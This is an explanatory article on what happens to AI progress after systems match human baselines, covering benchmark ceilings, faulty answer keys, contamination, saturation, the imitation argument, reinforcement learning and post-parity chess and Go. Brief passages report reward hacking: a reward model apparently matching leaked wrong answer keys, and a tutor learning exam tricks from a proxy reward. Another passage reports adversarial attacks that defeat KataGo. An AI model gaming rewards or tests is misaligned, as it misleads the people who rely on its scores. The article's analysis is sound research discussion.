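# What happens to AI progress after systems match humans on benchmarks

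## What it means for AI to reach human level on a test

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions and an answer key. The people who build a benchmark often give the same tasks to a group of humans, whose score is the human baseline. A system reaches human parity on the benchmark when its score equals that baseline. Systems have done this on many tests of written knowledge, mathematics and programming, but it is less clear what happens to progress afterwards.

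Suppose a test has 100 science questions. Adults without special training answer 40 correctly on average, and the best specialist answers 85. The answer key is wrong on five questions, so someone who knew all the science would score 95. An AI system now scores 85, and a year later its developer releases a better one. The improvement may appear in the test score, with the new system scoring 90 and its successor 94. Or the score may hardly change, but the new system can carry out agentic tasks, which involve taking many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program. The gains may also be in something that is hard to score or that nobody scores, like the soundness of a legal argument or the choice of a research problem. One year's progress could include some of each.

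A score that stays at 94 could also mean that the new system is no better than the last one. It is hard to tell whether a system has stopped improving or the test can no longer measure the improvement.

### The average person, the best expert and the highest possible score

On the invented test, the average person scores 40, the best expert scores 85, and the highest attainable score is 95. A system that passes the average person may still be far below the best expert, and once it passes the best expert, its score can rise by at most ten more points.

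Whether a system has reached human level on a test depends on which humans it is compared with. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs, got 34.5% right, where blind guessing among four options gives 25%. The expert figure of 89.8% is a rougher estimate. It combines the 95th-percentile scores of real exam candidates, where these were available (around 87% for the US medical licensing exams), with educated guesses for the other subjects. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, scored 43.9%, which was above the crowd workers' score but slightly less than half the expert estimate.

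Which people belong in the baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want to compare AI systems with human cognition in general, so they propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the system. They would report the share of the sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost everyone in it. They hesitate to use the best person's score as the baseline because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, has at least two experienced researchers attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. Since different people can do best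 on different tasks, the combined baseline may be higher than any one of them could reach.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* illustrates how much the result depends on the definition of human level. In 2025, Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, brought about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to MIT and gave them 23 problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours, with internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, which is above the first figure and well below the second. Neither comparison is quite fair, because no team had specialists in all the fields, and accepting a solution from any team gives the humans eight attempts to the model's one. With 23 problems, one extra solution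 also raises a score by more than four percentage points.

Epoch then reweighted the results to match the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark and got human baselines of about 30% and 52%. But this correction is hard to trust, because it would also have put o4-mini at about 37%, when the model scored 19% on the full benchmark. All this makes "human level" close to meaningless without a description of the humans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers who include a human baseline to state at least how many people took part and what qualifications they had.

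### Faulty questions and leaked answers

The highest attainable score depends on the test, not on people's abilities. This test ceiling is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated from the results that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Some questions are unclear or refer to a missing equation. Others have no correct option, two correct options, or the wrong letter in the answer key. In the virology section, the experts found faults in 57% of the questions.

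Subtracting the share of faulty questions gives MMLU a ceiling of roughly 93.5%. This is an approximation, since a system can still be marked correct on a faulty question by luck, or by picking whichever of two correct options the answer key lists. The ceiling is less than four points above the estimated expert level, so a system slightly better than the experts and one far better would get similar MMLU scores.

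Even the people who build a test can misjudge the highest achievable score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42% of them. Not every error makes a problem unanswerable, so the highest achievable score before the update may have been higher than 58%, but the 10% assumption was still far too low. The MIT contest took place before the correction, so either side may have lost a point because of a wrong answer key.

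Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. It occurs when test questions or their answers are in a system's training data, so the system can recall what it should have worked out. Faulty questions help detect this, because a system that reasons well should disagree with a wrong answer key. In professional law and formal logic, Gema's team found that models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and interpreted this as possible memorisation.

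*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applied the idea to 114 models and seven benchmarks. On questions whose answer keys the method had flagged as wrong, one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) agreed with the key 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Leaked answers would explain this, as would heavy tuning towards the style of those particular benchmarks, and the model's answers alone cannot show which happened. In either case, a score above the estimated ceiling is a reason for suspicion.

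### Why a score flattens while ability keeps rising

A simple curve links ability to score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used it to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one common scale. With the steepness of the curve fixed at 1 and a test ceiling c added, it reads:

score = c / (1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are measured in the same units, and the formula uses only the difference between them. When they are equal, the system scores half of c. Land and Bikel fit a similar curve to each question, with an upper limit that corresponds to c and represents the probability that even an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. The formula leaves out guessing, which would raise the bottom of the curve to about 25% on a four-option test.

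| Ability minus difficulty | Score with no faulty items (c = 100%) | Score with 5% faulty items (c = 95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |

Each row adds the same amount of ability, but going from 0 to 1 adds 23 points on the flawless test, while going from 3 to 4 adds only 3. When a system's ability matches the test's difficulty, many questions are at the edge of what it can do, so a small improvement lets it answer many more correctly. Near the top, most questions are already easy for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the corresponding point that questions close to the current frontier of difficulty provide most of the information about which system is better.

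Progress is easier to see in the failure rate. On the flawless test, a system at gap 2 fails about 12% of questions, at gap 3 about 5%, and at gap 4 about 2%, so each step still removes about 60% of the remaining failures. Faulty items distort the failure rate too. In the last row of the right-hand column, the system loses about seven marks, five of them because the answer key is wrong.

Noise in a benchmark can hide real weaknesses in a model. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed on things as simple as elementary-school word problems.

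On a harder test, with its difficulty set three units higher, the systems at gaps 3 and 4 on the old test are at gaps 0 and 1, and they score 50% and 73%. The same improvement that raised the score by 3 points on the old test raises it by 23 on the new one. If ability had stopped rising, scores on the harder test would be flat too. The curve alone cannot show whether ability is still rising or has stopped, because scores near the ceiling should look flat in both cases.

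Ho and colleagues in effect do this with many tests at once. They use models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, then estimate a capability index, a single score for each model based on all its results. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which they concede is not literally true. Claude models, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If progress after parity is mainly in a few domains, a single score will obscure that unevenness.

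### Saturation and stagnation

People usually call a used-up test "saturated", but they use the term loosely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score near the test's ceiling. If the top systems are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark is in stagnation.

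"Statistically" matters here. On a test of n questions a score s has a standard error of about √(s(1 − s)/n). For two systems that score 88% and 95% on 100 questions, the difference has to exceed roughly 7.7 points before it clears the customary 95% confidence threshold, and it is only 7. A whole unit of ability, from gap 2 to gap 3 in the table, disappears into chance. With 1,000 questions the threshold falls to about 2.4 points and the difference is plain. (Comparing the two systems question by question can detect somewhat smaller differences.)

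Akhtar and colleagues left human parity out of this definition because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because systems that have all passed the human score can still differ clearly from one another. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is one saturated test. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, lists the top three systems on its *GPQA Diamond* page at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% as of 1 September 2026, and it no longer runs the test on new models. In Epoch AI's podcast transcript *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, the head of Epoch's benchmarking team, dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after the test was created. He thinks a saturated test still has some value because it establishes that systems can answer questions of that sort. It doesn't establish whether they can do a scientist's job.

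Stagnation can end when a breakthrough in how models work spreads their scores apart again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example. The two conditions are hard to tell apart in practice because the highest achievable score is rarely known. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for it. By that measure, a plateau at 60% looks the same whether the systems can't answer the remaining questions or 40% of the questions are broken. Only a check of the questions, like the one Epoch did on FrontierMath, can show which is true.

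### Where measurement can go next

GPQA follows a recipe that Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares obsolete. In this recipe, the tasks are text only, they take an expert several hours at most, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts beat AI. In May 2026, Epoch advised giving up at least one of these properties and accepting that the resulting test takes more time and money to build.

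The easiest change to a benchmark is probably to stop limiting it to text. Epoch's staff laid out and numbered the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. Epoch has no strong human baseline for this task, only light trials suggesting that people can do it in well under half an hour. Its broader view that AI systems are worse at visual and spatial reasoning than at reasoning in text is also an impression. If that impression is right, AI systems could still improve a good deal at other tasks after their scores on written tests stop rising.

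Gains in agentic work would show on longer tasks. Tests that only give a model a very long text to read may soon be too easy. On GraphWalks, one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 80%, while earlier models had stayed under 40%. Epoch expects more from long runs of a strategy game, where a player has to improve from one game to the next, and from very large programming projects, such as writing a C compiler as efficient as those in common use. Task length can also be the unit of measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates systems by how long their tasks take skilled people.

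Benchmarks that are easy to grade are limited to tasks whose results a program or answer key can check quickly and reliably. Much valuable work consists of tasks whose quality only informed people can judge, often slowly and with disagreement. Epoch suggests using the procedures that professions already have for judging such work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for human contestants. Law reviews, short-story competitions and best-paper awards at conferences could serve a similar purpose. They might show gains in domains that standard benchmarks miss, though a prize jury produces far fewer data points than an answer key.

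The remaining option is to drop the requirement that experts beat AI. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. Benchmarks can also use optimisation tasks. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a system can speed up numerical programs. Such a task may have a human baseline, but systems that have passed it can still outscore one another.

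## Theoretical arguments about a limit at human level

Tests that experts fail are only useful if AI systems can do better than the experts, and there are reasons to doubt that they can. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote. If it learns by imitating people, it might stop improving once it is about as good as they are. Its scores would then level off too, no matter how good the tests were.

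### The imitation argument

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model predicts text. It takes in a passage up to some point and gives every possible next word a probability. Training then adjusts the model so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. (Models in fact work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The argument for a limit at human level has four steps:

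1. Training rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes.
2. If 30% of the people who answer some question get it wrong, the best possible prediction gives the wrong answers a combined probability of 30%.
3. A model that answers by drawing at random from its predictions will be wrong 30% of the time too.
4. Once its predictions match what people write, training has nothing left to correct, and the model's scores level off near those of its sources.

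Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that, in an idealised setting, a model trained on experts' answers can't beat the best expert. They assumed that a randomly chosen expert answers each question in the training data, and that the model learns from unlimited data without error. The model then reproduces the average of the experts' answer distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

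The proof holds only if the model answers in proportion to what it has read. It also treats a text as only an expert's answer to a question, and it doesn't cover training after pretraining. There are replies to the imitation argument on each of these points.

### Predicting people can be harder than being one of them

Human text often depends on things that the writer knew and the reader doesn't. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a list in which each product of two prime numbers is followed by the two primes. Someone writing the list might pick 89 and 97, then multiply them to get 8,633. To predict what comes after 8,633, a model has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage this for large primes, but the example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

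Predicting ordinary text is similarly demanding. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model predicting their results section has to work out the result beforehand. A person may spend days writing an essay, while the model has a fixed amount of computation for each word. Even mistakes can be hard to predict, since it helps to know both the right answer and how this particular person goes wrong. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being equally error-prone herself.

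So step 4 is wrong about training, which can still correct a model's prediction errors after the model has matched its sources. This doesn't mean that a real model will surpass them. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that the lowest possible prediction error is a poor guide to the error a particular system will reach. Predicting well enough to function like a typical person is also much easier than predicting almost perfectly.

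*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if we describe an AI system as predicting the next token, then a person, described at the same level, predicts the next sensation. If that's right, we can infer very little about how capable a system can become from the fact that it is a predictor.

A model with more ability than its sources might still give the answer a typical person would give, because that is the best prediction. Its benchmark score would then stay at human level even though its ability was higher. To get the better answer, developers have to change how the model answers or what it learns from.

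### Pooling many people's answers

Changing how the model answers is the simpler of the two. A model can give its most probable answer every time, rather than drawing at random from its predictions as step 3 assumes. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model draws in proportion to its probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable option.

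Picking the most probable answer works like taking a vote among the sources. If three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five judges, this rises to 83.7%. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time no matter how many judges vote. On questions that each judge gets right only 40% of the time, a vote among three independent judges lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

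A vote can also combine different kinds of knowledge. For example, a test might have four options per question, with half the questions on chemistry and half on law. One expert knows all the chemistry and guesses on the law questions, and the other knows all the law and guesses on chemistry. Each scores 62.5%, and so does a model that answers in proportion to what the two of them write. In the pooled answers, the right answer to every question has a probability of 62.5% and each wrong one has 12.5%, so a model that always picks the most probable answer scores 100%. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result for experts who are perfect in their own areas and guess elsewhere.

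Researchers also tested the idea on chess in 2024, using small models. They trained the models on text records of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. Each model learned only from players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models then played against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels that the researchers had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140.

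At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, above every player they had learned from. (Another passage in the paper puts the model with the 1000 limit at about 1450.) The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, as the theory predicts. Most of the gain came from a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

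The model with a limit of 1500 did not play better than its sources. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger players varying less in their moves, which leaves fewer independent errors to cancel. They did find less variety in the games of the higher-rated groups, but they could only measure it in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames. If they are right, pooling helps less as the sources get better, which makes it a poor way to surpass the best experts. Their experiment shows that a model can remove errors, but they say it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

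### Learning from checked results

Developers can also change what the model learns from. After pretraining, they commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, describes a widely used version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, for example eight. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and scores the attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more probable and the steps in the others less probable.

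Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so the first step of the imitation argument no longer applies. The list of primes shows why the model could then exceed human ability. A program can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, even if no person knows how to find them. In Go, the rules determine the winner, and programs that learned by playing against themselves surpassed the best human players.

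Reward training needs checkable results because the model learns whatever earns the reward. When people give the reward, the model learns to produce what they approve of. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that this usually puts a ceiling on the system's performance, because it can't discover strategies that the human raters undervalue. With a faulty answer key, the model similarly learns to give the wrong answers that the key rewards. Reliable checks are much easier to build for sums and computer programs than for essays and research plans. So if reward training is what takes systems past human level, progress after parity should come sooner in tasks with checkable answers than in tasks that depend on judgement.

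The training also needs some successes. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, there is no correct attempt to make more probable. This raises the question of whether reward training can teach a model to do anything it couldn't already do occasionally.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to answer it by comparing models before and after reward training. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

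pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical benchmark with two problems shows how this can reverse a comparison. The base model, which has had no reward training, solves the first problem on 5% of attempts and the second on 2%. After reward training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | After reward training, average pass@k |
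| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 42% | 50% |
| 64 | 84% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Most benchmarks report something close to the first row, where the training looks very successful. The last row shows that the training also left the model unable to solve a problem it could solve before.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems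 solved within 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

Yue and colleagues got a different result for distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that the new ability came from the teacher, but it doesn't explain how the teacher acquired it. They limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result. They also suggest that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain new kinds of experience.

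With 256 attempts, a model can get the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs (2025)* replaced pass@k with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. It confirmed that base models catch up with trained models on pass@k, but found that the base models often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The trained models scored well even on the strictest version of the new measure.

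This weakens the original result for mathematics, although another language model checked the reasoning and may have made mistakes. Yue and colleagues had also read some solutions themselves. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, 24 of 25 had at least one correctly reasoned solution, but this is a small sample of easy material. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

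Papers from 2026 have continued the dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2026)* argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning capacity if training follows a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning (2026)* also casts doubt on the quality of the trained models' reasoning, since rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the written reasoning can be checked or that it led to the answer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning (2026)*, the prevailing view is that training mainly makes the base model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

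The line between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one may be less clear than either side suggests. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right. A base model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in 1,024 attempts, so repeated testing would show that it can do the task. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time, which looks like better reliability. With twenty steps, the base model succeeds about once in a million attempts and the trained model 12% of the time. No realistic test would show the base model succeeding, so the same improvement per step looks like a new ability.

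The figures are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and a good system can notice and repair its errors. Still, they suggest that Yue and colleagues could be right about short problems even if the same training lets models complete agentic tasks they couldn't before. The training also helps in work without an automatic checker, because one good answer among 256 is of little use if nobody can tell which one it is.

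### Learning by acting

Silver and Sutton accept part of the imitation argument. They think copying people is enough to make a system competent at many tasks but probably not superhuman at many important ones. In their view, high-quality human data is running out, and it can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They conclude that the next source of data has to be the system's own experience, which can keep improving as the system does.

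Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software. Silver and Sutton want to extend this way of learning beyond mathematics. Systems would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation, and they would act through computers and instruments as well as text.

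The rewards would come from measured consequences. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials from their tensile strength. People could still supply some of the rewards by reporting consequences, such as how a cake tasted when they ate it, rather than giving a prejudgement, as an expert does when predicting from the recipe that the cake will be good.

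The argument is weakest where it extends from games and proofs to everything else. AlphaProof has an exact test of success, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems never extended to open-ended problems. A measured quantity may also be a poor stand-in for the real goal. A language tutor that learns from exam results could become good at teaching exam tricks without teaching much of the language. Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust the reward as they go, which could help if the users notice the problem.

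Feedback can also be slow. A program passes or fails its tests in seconds, but it takes months to find out whether a fitness plan worked. So even if Silver and Sutton are right, learning by acting would probably bring gains first in agentic tasks with quick and reliable feedback, such as programming.

### Changing what is tested

*The Second Half* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, puts less weight on new ways of learning. Yao thinks the field already has a recipe that works across very different tasks. A system is first pretrained on a huge amount of language, then trained by reinforcement learning in which it can reason in words before it acts. Pretraining supplies general knowledge, and reasoning lets the system apply it to new situations. Pretraining wasn't enough without reasoning. One of Yao's early systems was built on a pretrained language model but couldn't reason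 before it acted. It took millions of training steps to improve at a single text-based game, and what it learned didn't carry over to new games.

If the recipe is that general, a harder exam of the usual kind only postpones saturation. Yao worries about what he calls the utility problem. AI systems have beaten most people on law and university entrance exams and reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming olympiads, yet the economy had hardly changed when he wrote. He suspects that tests leave out basic features of real work.

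On a benchmark, a system usually receives a task and completes it without talking to anyone, while a customer-service agent has to ask questions and respond to the answers. Benchmarks also score each task separately, whereas a software engineer gets better at fixing a large program as she learns her way around it. A system can score well without being able to learn from one task to the next. Yao wants new tests that involve other people and memory, which would show what the recipe can't yet do and push researchers to improve it.

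Yao's diagnosis may be incomplete. New technology can take years to affect the economy even when it works, because firms have to reorganise around it, so slow growth doesn't prove that the tests were wrong. Yao also doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from missing memory or missing interaction. But he agrees with Silver and Sutton that memory matters. They think systems should keep learning from one task to the next, and he thinks benchmarks should measure whether they do.

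### When chance sets the limit

None of these methods helps with a question whose answer is partly a matter of chance. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best strategy is to predict heads on every throw, which is right 70% of the time in the long run. Someone who imitates the coin by predicting heads on a random 70% of throws is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A better strategy can raise accuracy from 58% to 70%, but nobody can exceed 70% without more information about the throw. The remaining 30% error comes from what is called irreducible uncertainty.

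On such a task, a person who always says heads has already reached the test ceiling, even though the answer key has no errors. People can also fall short of the ceiling. If a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 70% of the time and the other 30%, someone who can't tell them apart is right half the time, while someone who can is right 70% of the time. An AI system could beat most people by recognising the coins, but its accuracy would still stop improving at 70%.

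Several real tasks may resemble the coin:

- Elections and share prices depend on events that haven't happened yet, so forecasting contests probably have a ceiling below perfect accuracy.
- Two patients with the same records can respond differently to a treatment.
- The outcome of an experiment may depend on conditions that its description leaves out.
- In some judgement tasks the uncertainty lies in the judges. If jurors split 70 to 30 over every pair of short stories, no system can agree with a randomly chosen juror more than 70% of the time.

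Other tasks only seem unpredictable. A very large number completely determines its factors, even if they look as random as a coin toss, and a better method or more computation could find them. Mathematical proofs and programs with clear requirements are similar, so unpredictability gives no reason for progress on them to stop at human level.

For most practical questions, nobody knows how much of the error is due to chance. Giving forecasters more information or more time is one way to investigate. If they become more accurate, the earlier plateau was not the limit. If they don't, chance is a plausible explanation, but a better forecaster might still find a pattern the others missed.

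## What happened in chess, Go, image recognition and language tests after parity

Computers reached human parity in chess, Go, image recognition, speech transcription and reading tests between 1997 and 2021, mostly with programs built for one task. Chess and Go programs kept improving after parity, as their games against each other showed. On the other tests, the answer key limited how high scores could go, and several parity claims relied on weak human baselines.

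### Chess

Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the formula predicts the share of points the player will win, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 76%, a lead of 400 to 91% and a lead of 800 to 99%. After each game, the ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a typical factor of 10, a player who leads by 400 points gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. The formula for the expected score is the same curve that links ability to benchmark scores, with the opponent's rating in place of the test's difficulty.

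A rating can therefore stop registering improvement too. An engine (a chess program) 800 points above the world champion would score 99% against him, and one 1,200 points above would score 99.9%, so games against people would hardly show which engine was stronger. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a match between Stockfish 14, a leading engine of 2021, and an engine from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match could not show how large the gap was. Elo works far above human level only because engines can play other engines of similar strength.

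IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under standard tournament time controls in 1997, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The match lasted six games, too few to prove that Deep Blue deserved the higher rating. The top machine rating on a Swedish list passed the top human rating in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the best human's rating at about 2,800 and a leading program's at about 3,400, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of 97% for the program.

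Engines have continued to improve since then. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates versions of Stockfish at three time limits:

| Version | Released | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | November 2018 | 3129 | 3322 | 3393 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

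In very long games, Stockfish gained about 65 rating points a year from version 10 to version 14, and about 22 a year from version 14 to version 18. The engine may be getting closer to perfect play, which would limit further gains even in chess. Strong engines also draw many of their games, which narrows the rating gaps between them, so some of the slowdown may come from how strength is measured.

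The measured gain also depends on the opponents. Stockfish's developers reported that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, but the index shows a gain of 10 to 31. Tests against an engine's own predecessor seem to exaggerate progress. Between versions 3 and 13, the gains in such tests totaled 631 points, while a rating list with many different engines showed a gain of 379. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 in its developers' tests, so a list with many engines may show a smaller gain.

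Faster computers explain only part of the improvement. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, but according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 blog post, Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. The estimate comes from games in which the engine could examine far fewer positions than usual. The post's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimates the same engine's rating at about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 PC.

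A comparison of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 separates the effects of hardware and software more directly. Similarly priced computers became about eight times faster between 2013 and 2021. With eight times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap or 30% of the 631-point one. It needed 32 times the power to match Stockfish 13. The tests used only very fast games, so the shares may differ at tournament speed. By contrast, brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* gives rough figures for an older engine, Crafty, in which hardware accounts for two thirds of the gain.

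So there is no fixed split, but software improvements have clearly mattered well above human level. In August 2020, Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. Its rating rose by 90 to 168 points between versions 11 and 12, depending on the time limit. Stockfish's developers say version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

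An earlier version of Stockfish lost a match to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Stockfish was by then far stronger than any human, so it took another program to expose its weaknesses.

### Go

Progress in Go was faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives ratings of 3,144 for the version that beat Fan, 3,739 for the one that beat Lee, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for Zero. The best human player, Ke Jie, had a rating of about 3,700.

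AlphaGo's rating rose by over 1,400 points after the match with Lee Sedol, even though it used less hardware during play. The version that beat him ran on 48 of Google's AI chips, and AlphaGo Zero ran on four. AlphaGo Zero beat that older version 100–0, which shows little about the size of the gap. It beat Master 89–11, close to the roughly 87 wins in 100 predicted by its 327-point rating lead.

Silver and colleagues also tested the imitation argument directly by training the same kind of network to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. In Go, at least, imitating humans limited how well the system played, and learning from results removed that limit. AlphaGo Zero had 29 million practice games to learn from.

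AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, a simple sequence of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a much more serious gap. They trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in a similar way. This took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

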